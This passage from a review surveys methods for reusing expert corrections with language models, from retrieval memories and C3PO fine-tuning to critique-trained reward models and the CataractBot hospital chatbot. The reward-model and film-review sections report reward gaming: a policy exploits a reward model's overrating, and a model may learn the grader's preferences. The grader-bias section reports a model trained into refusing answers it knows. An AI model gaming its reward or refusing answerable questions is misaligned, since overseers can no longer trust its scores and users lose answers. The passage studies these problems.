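The 98% is impressive but comes from an easy setting. There were only five word relations, so after one clarification of each common phrasing, the memory had an entry for almost anything a user could ask. On the unscrambling task, searching for the right correction was no more accurate than including all the recent ones. But including them all made the prompts longer and about three times as expensive, and GPT-3 could only take 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) at a time.

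### Finding a correction when the wording differs

The moral judgements were harder because situations that look unrelated can call for the same feedback. In one stored situation, Tom hated skating because he had no sense of balance, and the feedback is that this is about practising more when you want to improve your skills. That feedback also fits a new situation in which Jordyn is trying to get better at soccer, but an ordinary search may miss it because the two descriptions share hardly any words, or may fetch something misleading.

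Madaan and colleagues first tried to train an embedding f that places situations close together when their feedback is similar. For two situations xᵢ and xⱼ with feedback fbᵢ and fbⱼ, training was meant to minimise

(cos(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)) − cos(fbᵢ, fbⱼ))²

where cos is cosine similarity. The training was unstable. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to extremely dissimilar situations that have identical feedback, which a model can't learn to put together from limited data.

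Their second method, GUD-IR, has a model guess the feedback before it searches. A smaller language model reads the new situation x and writes a rough version of the feedback it would expect, g(x). The program then picks the stored feedback closest to this guess:

chosen feedback = the fbⱼ with the smallest distance |g(x) − fbⱼ|

For Jordyn, the guess might be "working to get better at a sport", which is much closer to the feedback about practising than Jordyn's situation is to Tom's. The search compares feedback with feedback, so the wording of the situations matters less. A developer can also read the guess to understand more easily why the system chose a particular entry.

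Accuracy was 34.4% without memory, 38.5% with ordinary retrieval and 45.2% with GUD-IR, so better matching accounted for more than half of the total gain. GPT-3 remained unchanged, but the smaller model needed training on situations with correct feedback, which brought back some of the expense MemPrompt was meant to avoid.

GUD-IR also requires the model that writes the guess to have a rough idea of what the feedback should be, a weakness that would matter more with expert feedback. If the model doesn't connect a question about metformin with kidney function, its guess won't mention kidneys, and the search will probably miss the pharmacist's critique. The search may be worst at finding critiques that contain information the model lacks.

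About a third of the misreadings that Madaan and colleagues sampled in this task came from poor retrieval. In one, a man looks at his former girlfriend's Instagram and feels great because she is less pretty than she used to be. The system fetched feedback about looking at someone's social media, which was part of the situation but not what the judgement depended on, and judged his behaviour good. According to the dataset, the situation is about judging people by their looks, and the behaviour is bad.

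### PRIM: only "correct" or "incorrect"

Newer models accept much longer prompts and can usually follow written advice without special examples, so later systems tend to put the stored record straight into the prompt. They differ more in what the record contains. *Capturing LLM Cases for RAG Reuse*, an August 2026 workshop paper by Yin and Leake, describes the sparest version, a system called PRIM that receives only a verdict on whether each answer was correct. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means searching for relevant text and adding it to a model's prompt.)

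PRIM stores the question, the model's answer and the verdict as a case. If the answer was wrong, the model also writes an explanation of why, without being given the right answer. For each new question, PRIM retrieves the most similar case. In a second version, the model tries again after a wrong answer, and PRIM keeps only the cases in which one of the two attempts succeeded.

Yin and Leake tested six models, including Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1 nano and phi-4, on 1,985 multiple-choice questions in history, science and mathematics. Averaged over the 18 combinations of model and subject, accuracy was 80.2% for the baseline (the same models without any cases), 82.1% with the first version and 83.2% with the second. With the first version, accuracy rose in 14 combinations, stayed the same in two and fell in two. Only four of the differences from the baseline were statistically significant. The rise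 in phi-4's mathematics accuracy from 78.8% to 90.9% accounts for about a third of that version's average gain. Yin and Leake give no cost figures, but retrieving one case should add relatively little text to a prompt.

Memory also caused errors. With the second version, GPT-4.1 nano correctly answered 23 history questions that it had missed without memory. Its total rose by only 11, so it must have missed 12 others that it had previously answered correctly. Some of these changes may be chance variation between runs. Still, a developer who looked only at the total would not see that new mistakes offset about half of the improvements.

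It isn't clear whether the feedback caused the improvement. In an example from the paper, GPT-4.1 nano reads a passage from President Johnson's veto of the Reconstruction Acts and picks the wrong twentieth-century parallel. On its second attempt, it correctly chooses Justice Murphy's dissent in *Korematsu* and explains that it had overlooked the protection of individual rights. A later question asks which president wrote the passage. The model chooses Jackson without the earlier case in its prompt, but correctly chooses Johnson with it. Because both questions are about the same passage, the earlier discussion could have helped even without the feedback. Yin and Leake didn't test a version that retrieves old questions and answers without feedback, which would have separated the two effects.

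An answer key supplied a verdict for every question. An expert could review many more answers by marking them right or wrong than by writing comments, so it would be useful to know whether these marks are enough. But an expert can't mark everything, and PRIM's results don't show how much it would gain if only one answer in twenty had a verdict. The model also writes the explanations itself, and wrong ones go into the memory unchecked.

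### Cases against guidelines

*Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (October 2025, revised with newer models in May 2026) is the most systematic comparison of the two kinds of memory. A model answers a question, receives the correct answer from the dataset, and writes a critique of its own attempt. The system can use these critiques as cases, retrieving the five whose questions are most similar to the new one. It can also have the model summarise all the critiques into a list of guidelines that goes into every prompt. The revised version tests each kind of memory alone and both together on six models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout.

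One baseline is the model with no memory. The other retrieves five similar questions with their correct answers but without critiques, a kind of control that PRIM lacks. The table shows average accuracy in percent over the six models, calculated from the study's separate results.

| Task | No memory | Cases without critiques | Cases with critiques | Guidelines | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting items by three conditions | 50.3 | 48.8 | 57.9 | 58.3 | 59.4 |
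| Choosing the paper that an article cites | 87.9 | 91.3 | 94.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Judging technical medical statements | 67.5 | 66.6 | 66.0 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| Predicting users' tastes (four datasets) | 53.9 | 59.7 | 63.9 | 59.2 | 64.2 |
| All seven datasets | 60.2 | 63.6 | 67.7 | 63.8 | 68.3 |

Compared with using both kinds of memory, leaving out the guidelines lowers the average score by half a point, and leaving out the cases lowers it by more than four. Removing the critiques from the cases, so that the model sees only old questions and correct answers, also lowers it by about four points. The critiques therefore contributed something beyond the answers, although a model wrote them.

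On some tasks, the guidelines may have helped little because they described what a capable model would do anyway. For example, when the task was to choose which of two papers a medical article cites, the guidelines were to pick the paper most relevant to the article, avoid general topics and look for key themes. Accuracy was slightly lower with these guidelines than with no memory. Guidelines helped much more on sorting, where every question calls for the same kind of procedure. The accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 58% to 72% with guidelines alone but stayed at 57.6% with cases. Guidelines probably help most when all the questions need the same method and the model doesn't already follow it.

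The medical statements are the closest of these tasks to the pharmacist's work, and here memory didn't help. According to the study, this is because each question depends on specific facts that other questions rarely share. A critique about one drug doesn't help assess a statement about another, however similar the sentences look. Differences of a point or two on 250 test questions are too small to show that memory was harmful. But memory produced no average improvement across six models and three ways of using critiques, and a field made up mostly of isolated facts may offer little to reuse unless experts have reviewed something very close to the new question.

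The quality of the critiques may also be to blame. In one example, a model wrongly answers that stopping a short course of proton pump inhibitors (drugs that reduce stomach acid) makes symptoms worse. Its reflection for future use is that people sometimes wrongly attribute rebound effects to medical treatments and that each class of drugs has its own profile. This is true but too general to help much with later answers. A gastroenterologist might have named the drugs, doses and durations for which rebound is a concern. No expert wrote a critique for the study, so it did not test whether such detail would have helped with other questions.

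Some evidence suggests that it matters who writes a critique. The October 2025 version, which used partly different models, compared critiques that three open models wrote for themselves with critiques from OpenAI's models. With the OpenAI models' critiques, the gain over the better baseline on the factual tasks rose from 9.1 to 14.4 points for Mixtral 8x22B, from 6.8 to 10.1 for Llama 4 Scout, and from 1.7 to 4.5 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. The models writing the critiques had the correct answers in both cases, so the improvement must have come from the explanations. Good expert critiques could therefore plausibly do better still, but a stronger model's explanation may suit another language model in ways that an expert's terse note doesn't.

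The same version also measures how readily a model accepts a critique, which it calls suggestibility. The researchers give the model a critique of the very question it has to answer, written once to support the correct answer and once to support a wrong one. Suggestibility is the difference in accuracy:

S = accuracy with the correct critique − accuracy with the misleading critique

A score of 100% means that the model always follows the critique, even when the critique is wrong. On the medical statements, all five models scored above 93% when they saw a critique without the bare answer. Two of the five were also in the revised study, where memory did not raise medical accuracy. Since the models readily followed medical critiques, the more likely reason is that critiques of other questions contained nothing they could use.

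Megagon Labs' *Memory-Augmented Learning for LLM Agents Without Fine-Tuning* reports a moderate rank correlation, 0.40, between suggestibility and the gain from memory. But a model that readily accepts good critiques will also accept misapplied ones. The models were more suggestible when a critique appeared to come from the user rather than from a model, so an expert's name on a stored critique might make the model follow it more closely, even when it doesn't fit.

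Cases take more tokens to use than guidelines. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o mini used about 493,000 tokens per dataset to answer questions with cases, 146,000 with guidelines and 586,000 with both. Preparing the memory took 143,000 tokens for cases and 174,000 for guidelines. A busy service would prepare the memory once but answer questions every day, so guidelines would soon use far fewer tokens overall. In the 2026 version, critiques in the prompt partly offset their added tokens for models that reason at length before they answer. They shortened the reasoning text by about 32% on average, apparently because the model could rely on the earlier reasoning instead of working everything out again.

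### Guidelines in files that the model chooses by name

Including a list of guidelines in every prompt becomes more expensive as the list grows, and many of the guidelines will be irrelevant to any one request. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (January 2026), the model keeps its guidelines in separate text files and opens only those whose names look relevant. After receiving feedback on a piece of writing, it either starts a new file or revises an old one. Its instructions call for general file names, such as "research notes", so that the names will look relevant in later tasks.

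The tests use 42 writing and reasoning tasks in five categories, each with a scoring guide that the model can't see. Another language model scores the answer against the guide and writes a critique. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro each worked through three related tasks per category. On the first task, they did about as well as the same models without feedback. By the third, after two rounds of feedback, they did at least as well as self-critique, a method in which the model drafts an answer, criticises it against the scoring guide and rewrites it every time.

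Self-critique typically doubles or triples the number of tokens per answer. With memory, the early tasks require feedback, but later ones only require the model to read a file or two. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average cost per task with memory was much closer to its cost without any feedback than to its cost with self-critique.

In a longer test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked through 12 tasks from mixed categories in random order. It ended with eight memory files and an average score of 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.52 without memory or feedback. Each average covers only the last task in each category, or about five answers. The model kept the categories apart, as choosing files by name requires, but this is not very demanding with eight files. The researchers expect difficulties once there are thousands, because many names would sound alike and the model could no longer read the whole list.

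How much a gain from 0.52 to 0.78 means depends on what the model was learning. One scoring guide rewards film reviews with invented words, broken grammar and bits of computer code. No model would write like this without being told, so a normal review scores close to zero. After one critique, the model recorded that the user wanted this style, and later scores rose as high as 9.2 out of 10. This is useful for someone who has unusual requirements for all their texts. Learning that an answer about metformin was dangerous is different, because the film review instruction applies to a whole category of tasks and the model can easily tell which tasks belong to it.

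The same evaluator wrote the critiques and gave the scores, so a model could raise its scores by learning that evaluator's preferences. An expert who graded the texts independently might have seen a smaller improvement. The long test's only comparison was with a baseline that had neither memory nor feedback, so the test doesn't show whether rewriting critiques as guidelines worked better than storing them unchanged.

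Rewriting feedback as a guideline risks changing its meaning. In one of the study's examples, the feedback is that a response was too verbose and paid too little attention to photography. The resulting guideline is to prefer descriptions that blend the senses, avoid generic narrative and evoke the cinematography in unconventional language. It doesn't mention length, and the advice about blending the senses isn't in the feedback as quoted. The model may have taken that advice from another part of the critique, but someone who read only the guideline couldn't tell.

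Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, find that this problem is common when a language model repeatedly rewrites its past experience into general lessons. The lessons, they report, are often faulty even when the experience behind them was useful. They studied records of what AI agents had done rather than expert critiques, but the rewriting step is the same. After a few revisions, the pharmacist's advice about starting metformin could become "avoid metformin in kidney disease".

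Keeping the original critiques as cases makes it possible to check a guideline against its source. Relying on the cases alone also seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, judging by the half-point difference in the table above. Where guidelines are preferred because they are cheaper, an expert could review them. Eight short files would take a few minutes to read, and a mistake in one can affect every later answer that uses it.

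## Training corrections into the model, and the problem of scope, 2024 to 2026

Including stored corrections in every request uses tokens and can make a model's answers worse. In *Memento No More*, Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave the open model Llama-3.1-70B written hints for six kinds of question, on topics such as flights, restaurants and academic papers. The model got 96.9% of questions right when the prompt held only the hints for the relevant kind, and 88.4% when it held the hints for all six.

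Training corrections into the model's weights keeps the prompt short and removes the need for a search, which could miss the right entry. But a comment meant for a few requests can then change the model's replies to every request.

### Teaching the limits of one comment

*RLVF* calls this problem overgeneralisation and proposes a method called C3PO to reduce it. C3PO turns a single comment into a set of training examples, some of which show the model where the comment does not apply.

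One of the comments asks the model to answer specific Python coding questions with only a code snippet and no explanation. GPT-4 first lists categories slightly broader than the comment's topic, such as "data structures in various languages". They are broader on purpose, so that each contains some questions the comment covers and some it doesn't. C3PO then collects three kinds of prompt:

- In-scope prompts, to which the comment applies. GPT-4 writes these for each category, for example a request for a basic Queue class in Python.
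- Near-scope prompts, which look related but should get the same answer as before. GPT-4 writes these too. One asks whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing, which mentions Python but doesn't call for code.
- Out-of-scope prompts, which come from an existing dataset and have nothing to do with the comment, such as when the Haitian revolution began.

GPT-4 also has to reread its near-scope prompts and rewrite any that the comment does cover.

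Next, the model that will learn from the comment answers every prompt as it normally would. For the Queue class, it might write the code with a paragraph of explanation. It then sees the comment and revises this answer, leaving only the code. The two versions form a preference pair, with the revised answer y⁺ preferred to the original y⁻. The model does not revise its answers to near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, and these original answers are the ones to preserve.

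Training minimises a loss with three terms:

L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near-scope)

The first term uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train on preference pairs. For a prompt x, with π₀ for the original model and π for the model in training, it is

L_DPO = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))])

where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the revised answer becomes more likely, and the original less likely, than they were before training. The other two terms are ordinary supervised fine-tuning, −log π(y|x), where y is the model's old answer. They rise whenever the model moves away from what it used to say, so they hold its behaviour in place on prompts the comment doesn't cover.

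The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how far the first term can move the model. If π⁺ is the model when asked to revise its answer and π⁻ is the original model, the theoretical optimum for in-scope prompts is proportional to (π⁺)¹⁰/(π⁻)⁹. A model that reached this optimum would exaggerate the correction, strongly favouring answers typical of the revisions and untypical of its old style. One pass over the data is unlikely to reach it, but the formula suggests why a comment might affect prompts outside its scope if nothing constrained the model.

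The researchers tested C3PO on 100 comments with Mistral-7B, a small open model. They wrote half of the comments, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. GPT-4 also scored most of the results, but the researchers used simple rules for 14 comments on matters such as length. In the table, adherence is how much better the new answers follow the comment than the old ones did on in-scope prompts, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spillover is the average size of the change, in either direction, on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts. The combined score is (adherence + 1 − spillover)/2.

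| Method | Adherence | Spillover | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Comment in the prompt, with reasoning about its scope first | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Context distillation | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Context distillation with prompts to leave unchanged | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Preference pairs only | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

Context distillation trains a model to give, without seeing the comment, the answers it gave when the comment was in its prompt. Putting the comment in the prompt produced the highest adherence but also a lot of spillover, even though the prompt told the model to apply the comment only where it was relevant. C3PO had 70% less spillover and 17% less adherence than prompting did. Training on preference pairs alone did badly on both measures, so the terms that keep the model close to its original behavior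 seem to have helped it follow the comment as well. These terms can be weighted too heavily, since raising λ₂ above 0.1 sharply reduced adherence and only slightly reduced spillover.

Mistral-7B is old, and a current model would probably be better at judging when a comment in its prompt applies. The comments were also unusually easy to delimit because each stated when it applied ("when texting my girlfriend Maddie"), which experts seldom do. GPT-4 would have to infer from the pharmacist's remark about metformin that a man about to start the drug is in scope and that a woman who has taken it for six years is not. If it put her among the in-scope prompts, the model would be trained to make that mistake. But the generated prompts show the inferred scope in plain language, so a pharmacist could read a sample before training and remove the wrong ones, a check that C3PO doesn't include.

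C3PO stores what it learns from each comment in a small set of additional weights, and the researchers added together the sets for two comments. Across ten such pairs, adherence and spillover were practically the same as for each comment alone. If this worked for many comments, a developer could withdraw one by leaving out its weights, which would partly answer the objection that a trained model has no entry to delete. But the test combined only two comments at a time, and a team of experts might write hundreds.

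### Hints absorbed over three rounds

C3PO generates situations that a comment applies to, while Alakuijala and colleagues start from an agent's real mistakes. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, here by writing and running short Python programs. People read its failed attempts and write hints, and the agent is then trained to work without them.

In the first round, the hints describe the available tools and good ways of using them. The same model plays two parts, a teacher that sees the hints and a student that mostly doesn't. Training minimises

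KL(π_teacher(a | s, h) ‖ π_student(a | s))

where s is the task and the steps so far, a is the next step, h stands for the hints, and KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. This is context distillation again. Each part of the hints stays in the student's prompt with a probability of 0.1, partly so that the model keeps the habit of reading what its prompt contains.

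The second and third rounds deal with the mistakes that remain. In one example, the agent has to name the institutions that took part in a study. It collects one for each author, even though several authors may work at the same place. A researcher describes the mistake and writes the hint "Remember to remove duplicate institutions." A language model then reviews the agent's other attempts and finds every step with this mistake. The hint goes into the prompt at each of those points, the agent produces a better step, and training teaches the student to take that step without the hint.

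This is feedback reuse in which a language model does the matching. The researchers wrote 36 corrective hints for ToolQA, the question set mentioned above, and the reviewing model placed them at 167 steps. For OfficeBench, a set of office tasks involving emails, calendars and spreadsheets, it placed 24 hints at 96 steps. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved. "New templates" are ToolQA questions of a form that was not in the agent's training.

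| Agent | ToolQA, familiar templates | ToolQA, new templates | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all hints in the prompt | 88.4 | 74.7 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4o, all hints in the prompt | 92.8 | 87.1 | 89.9 |
| Trained Llama, round 1 | 91.8 | 79.7 | 82.8 |
| Trained Llama, round 2 | 95.7 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| Trained Llama, round 3 | 97.9 | 86.4 | 90.3 |

Alakuijala and colleagues emphasise the 97.9% figure, but the middle column is more informative about reuse. Scores there are much lower, yet the two corrective rounds raised them by 6.7 points, about as much as the 6.1 points gained on familiar templates. Corrections of some questions therefore helped with questions of a different form. Almost all of this gain came from the second round; the third added only 0.6 points, and scores fell on three of the six kinds of question. The gains can't all be attributed to the corrective hints, because the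 later rounds could also include complete runs made with the original hints. Without those runs, the third round reached 96.5% on familiar templates.

On ToolQA, the trained agent read about 5,600 tokens per task, while Llama with all the hints in its prompt read about 75,000.

The researchers wrote the hints themselves. They know a great deal about prompting language models, and they had an answer key that showed which attempts had failed. Many of their hints concerned procedure, such as printing a value before relying on it, and guidelines in the memory experiments also helped most with procedure. A hint that a particular drug is unsafe below a particular eGFR would apply to far fewer tasks.

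The study also did not measure spillover the way *RLVF* does. The trained agents did about as well as before on standard tests of coding and mathematics, which rules out broad damage. But overgeneralisation is most likely to occur on tasks close to the hints' scope, and those tests are far from it. For example, an agent that has learned to remove duplicate institutions might also remove them when asked how many authors work at each one.

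### A reward model that learns from critiques

Many expert critiques don't point to one step that can be corrected. A reader who finds a story lifeless may be able to explain why at length but not say which line to change. For tasks like this, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained, called the policy, produces many outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kinds that score well. Since no expert can score a hundred thousand stories, a second model, called the reward model, scores them instead.

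A reward model that has learned from an expert's critiques applies them to every output the policy produces. In the earlier formula for coverage, q is therefore 1, and coverage depends on p, the share of correct applications. Training then tends to lower p, because the policy is rewarded for any output that the reward model overrates. This eventually leads to over-optimisation, where the scores keep rising while the expert's opinion of the work falls.

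In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tried to prevent it by collecting new critiques as training went on. Language models stood in for human experts in both of their experiments. In one, Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan AI safety experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert model wrote a detailed critique of each piece, then scored it out of 100. The reward model was a copy of the model in training, adapted to grade as the expert model did.

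They measured success as the share of a gap that each method closed:

gap recovered = (final score − starting score)/(best score − starting score)

The expert gives all of these scores, and the best score is what the policy reached when the expert graded every output. For the stories, reaching it took roughly 150,000 graded samples, judging by the ratios Ye and Benton report, and raised the expert's average score by 39 points.

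The approach that needed fewer resources was to improve the reward model's instructions without changing its weights. The expert model turned ten critiques at a time into a rubric, and the system tried 20 rubrics and kept the three that agreed best with the expert. With about 3,000 expert samples, this recovered up to 35% of the gap for stories, compared with 8% for the same reward model using the expert's grading prompt and no critiques. For the experiment plans, rubrics also recovered about 35%, but the grading prompt alone had recovered 39%, so the critiques added nothing. Choosing between rubrics and checking for over-optimisation used most of the expert samples, while writing the rubrics used very few.

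Training the reward model on the critiques worked much better. For stories, about 7,500 samples closed about 80% of the gap, and about 50,000 closed all of it. For the experiment plans, closing the whole gap took a tenth as many samples as direct grading needed. Fine-tuning on a small number of critiques made the reward model agree less with the expert, and it took thousands to reverse this.

How soon over-optimisation returned depended on what the reward model had learned from. With only a grading prompt, it set in within a few hundred training steps. New rubrics helped once, but then the expert's marks stopped rising and soon began to fall. When the reward model was trained on the expert's marks without the critiques, over-optimisation returned fewer than 200 steps after each update, although this version had as much data as the most successful one. Reward models trained on full critiques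 generally prevented it for the 500 to 800 steps between updates, though training with the smaller amounts of data became unstable in later rounds. In a further test, a reward model trained on the critiques without the marks did just as well as one trained on both, so the critiques were evidently more useful than the marks.

Ye and Benton also restarted training from the beginning, using reward models saved at different stages. Those that had learned from critiques of later outputs recovered the whole gap. The first one, which had learned only from critiques of the untrained model's stories, did not. Its critiques were still true, but the policy had since developed faults they didn't mention. An archive of expert critiques would presumably miss new faults in the same way each time a company changed its model.

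It's uncertain how far these figures would hold with human experts. A reward model may be easier to train to imitate another language model than a human specialist, and specialists also disagree with one another. Each method had only one or two runs, on two tasks. The methods also still need many samples. At 15 minutes each, 7,500 critiques would take one expert about 1,900 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. A company that can have physicians review 700,000 responses could afford this, but a hospital probably couldn't.

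### What a model takes from its grader

Training can spread an expert's error as easily as a valid correction. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied which of a grader's errors and which parts of its knowledge spread, using 814 training runs with two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer the grader accepted earned 1 point, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned half a point, so answering was the better choice only when the model was more likely right than wrong. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing.

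The graders were answer keys, LLM judges, and artificial graders with errors the researchers had inserted by hand. None was a human expert, and all gave verdicts without critiques.

A grader's knowledge of single answers hardly carried over to new questions. When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, but only 9% of the effect appeared on new ones. Correct knowledge did little better. Yue and Vance compared the trained models with a rule that needs no grader, which samples 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and says "I don't know" where they agree least. Models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points out of 100 below this rule, and those trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far stronger model, scored 0.3 above it. Overall, a grader's knowledge corrected about one new answer in a hundred.

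A judge's bias against a whole category did carry over. The clearest case concerns capitals of states that no longer exist, such as the Ottoman Empire or Yugoslavia. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named 187 of these capitals in a separate test. Its training questions included 17 of the same kind. It answered 12 of them correctly, but a judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 capitals it had named in the separate test. It still named the capitals of present-day countries almost always.

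The judge rated correct answers about former states as likely to be correct, giving "Rome", for the Roman Republic, a probability of 96%. But a lenient judge teaches a model to answer everything, so the researchers had raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of answers. An answer then needed a probability above 98%, and the judge rejected nearly all answers about former states because it gave them slightly lower probabilities.

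To confirm that these twelve verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections into a fixed list and changed only those twelve by hand. They used a more lenient setting, at which the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused to answer for 5% of the former capitals it knew when all twelve were accepted, and for 90% when all twelve were rejected. At the stricter setting, four rejections among 750 training questions raised refusals from 31% to 85%.

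The trained model also separated former states from present-day ones more sharply than the judge had. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The model trained with it refused 89% for former states and 5% for present-day ones, which came close to a rule of refusing questions about former states. Training had not removed the knowledge, because when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital in 94% of the cases it had refused.

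Ordinary monitoring would not have revealed any of this. Models trained with strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, nearly the same as the 26.6 refused by models trained with equally strict random rejections. But the judges' models concentrated their refusals in certain categories. A majority vote of five judges didn't solve the problem, because the judges had the same doubts.

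None of this seems to depend on the grader being a language model. The fixed lists had the same effect without a judge, so a specialist who wrongly rejected nearly every answer of one recognisable kind probably would too. Suppose a pharmacist rejects every answer that names a dose for someone over 80, including the sound ones. A model trained on her verdicts might stop discussing doses with anyone over 80, and its overall accuracy could look unchanged. Yue and Vance recommend counting the grader's rejections for each kind of question before training, and the model's refusals for each kind afterwards. A second specialist could review any category in which the first rejected almost everything, though two people with the same training may share a blind spot, as the five judges did.

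The study doesn't show whether or how often experts make such errors. The judges' bias appeared mainly because of the strict threshold, and an expert who marks answers right or wrong has no such threshold. The effect may also be weaker outside short factual questions with an easy way to decline. Yue and Vance tried one other task, on refusals, where the judges' rejections did not cluster in particular categories, so the question remained open.

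An expert's knowledge of single answers can still be useful for training. A verdict can only change how the model chooses among answers it already gives, whereas a critique can add information the model lacked. The expert can also state in the critique where it stops applying. Llama had no stated limit when it generalized from eleven rejected capitals to former states in general. The pharmacist's note includes the limit "between 30 and 45", which leaves the model much less to guess, provided that training preserves the limits along with the advice.

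## Question-answering services that store experts' corrections, 2024 to 2026

Few organisations could collect the thousands of critiques it took to train a good reward model, but a store of corrections that a chatbot can look up needs far fewer. Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore, India, built one for CataractBot, a WhatsApp chatbot for people due to have cataract surgery and their attendants, the relatives or friends who accompany them. The surgeons and staff looking after those patients supplied the corrections, whereas the feedback in most of the memory experiments described earlier came from language models, crowd workers or simulated users.

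### From a doctor's correction to a stored answer

In the service described in *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), a patient types or speaks a question, or taps one that the bot suggests. GPT-4 classifies it as medical, logistical or small talk. For medical and logistical questions, a program uses embeddings to find the three most relevant passages in a knowledge base, which originally held the hospital's guidelines, consent form and answers to common questions. GPT-4 has to answer from these passages alone or say that it doesn't know. The patient gets an answer within seconds, with a question mark beside it to show that nobody has checked it yet.

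The patient's surgeon then receives the question and the answer, with a prompt asking whether the answer is "accurate and complete". Logistical questions go instead to a patient coordinator, who schedules operations. The patient sees a green tick if the expert taps "Yes", or a message to wait for a correction if the expert taps "No". The expert types the correction, in shorthand if need be, and GPT-4 writes a new answer that incorporates it, which goes to the patient without the expert seeing it. If the expert doesn't respond within three hours, the question also goes to a second doctor or coordinator.

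Every evening at eight, a senior cataract surgeon receives a spreadsheet of questions and corrected answers, chooses which to add to the knowledge base, and edits them. At three in the morning, a program adds the approved ones to a document that GPT-4 is instructed to prioritise. The surgeon alone decides what the bot will reuse, and in the pilot was also the second doctor and a co-author of the paper.

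The bot stores each question and its final answer, but not the faulty answer or the doctor's objection to it. A later reader therefore can't tell whether "avoid oily food" was medically necessary or one surgeon's habit.

An answer based on a stored correction still goes to an expert like any other. This should catch most misapplied corrections, though often hours after the patient has read the answer. Experts already review more than 90% of outputs directly (n/N), so reuse hardly affects coverage and can at most save them some typing.

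### A rise of 19 points

In *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024) analysed 24 weeks of use, during which 318 patients and attendants sent 1,992 messages. Seven experts (five doctors and two coordinators) verified 91.71% of the responses and corrected 18.06% of the answers. According to the paper, 76.08% of the corrections added information. That overall share is doubtful because the paper's separate figures for medical and logistical corrections are both lower, at 65.85% and 30.45%. Adding information was still the most common correction for both types.

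The experts marked 65.60% of answers as accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 84.62% in the last four. Sachdeva and colleagues call this an improvement of 19.02%, but it is a rise of 19.02 percentage points, or 29% in relative terms. They attribute the improvement to the growing knowledge base and conclude that the experts' workload fell.

The corrections quite plausibly helped. The senior surgeon approved 205 additions, and one good correction could serve many patients, because people awaiting the same operation at the same hospital ask many of the same questions. In addition, 37% of messages were taps on a question the bot suggested, which makes the questions even more similar.

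However, the study had no comparison group, which the journal version, *Utility of an LLM-powered experts-in-the-loop chatbot* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges. Several other changes could have raised the approval rate. The journal version reports the same deployment, which it dates to December 2023 to May 2024, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

One possible explanation is the mix of questions. Experts approved 84.5% of medical answers and 69.5% of logistical ones. At those rates, even a switch from purely logistical to purely medical questions would add only 15 points to the approval rate, so a shift between the two types can't be the whole explanation. But questions also vary within each type, and neither version reports how the mix changed over time.

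Another possibility is that the bot replied "I don't know" less often. Such replies became 7.84% less frequent, a figure that also seems to be in percentage points. According to the journal article, experts approved 88% of substantive answers but only 25% of "I don't know" replies. At those rates, the drop in "I don't know" replies would account for about 5 of the 19 points. Stored corrections may have caused much of that drop, but new documents could have too. In the pilot, Ramjee and colleagues had found that filling gaps on lens types, laboratory tests and insurance required adding documents by hand. The pilot ran from November 2023 to January 2024, so any such documents could have been added partway through the longer deployment.

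The experts may also have become less strict. Tapping "Yes" is easier than tapping "No" and writing a correction, and an expert who has approved the last twenty answers may read the next one less carefully. *Editing with AI* (2025), a study of doctors who edited model-written answers to patients, warns of this tendency to trust a machine's output. During the pilot, the senior surgeon mistakenly approved a hospital phone number with an extra digit, and the bot gave it to three people before somebody fixed it. An independent doctor could have checked for a change in strictness by grading answers from the first and last months in random order.

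The study did not measure the experts' workload directly. Answers waited an average of 160 minutes for verification, but nearly all of that was time before a busy surgeon looked at the phone. Other figures allow a rough estimate. The experts received about 75 answers a week, so a 19-point drop in the rejection rate would mean about 14 fewer corrections. Experts took an average of 1.6 minutes to send a correction after rejecting an answer, so this would save around 23 minutes a week, shared among seven people. However, the senior surgeon had to review about 12 proposed additions to the knowledge base each week, and the answers added were on average 84% longer than the operating experts' versions.

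Ramjee and colleagues state that the bot increased doctors' workload in the pilot. Both findings can be true, since checking may have become lighter after the first month but still left doctors with more work than they would have had without the bot.

### Corrections that save nobody any work

Experts left some questions unanswered, and these were mostly logistical. The table combines figures from both versions of the study.

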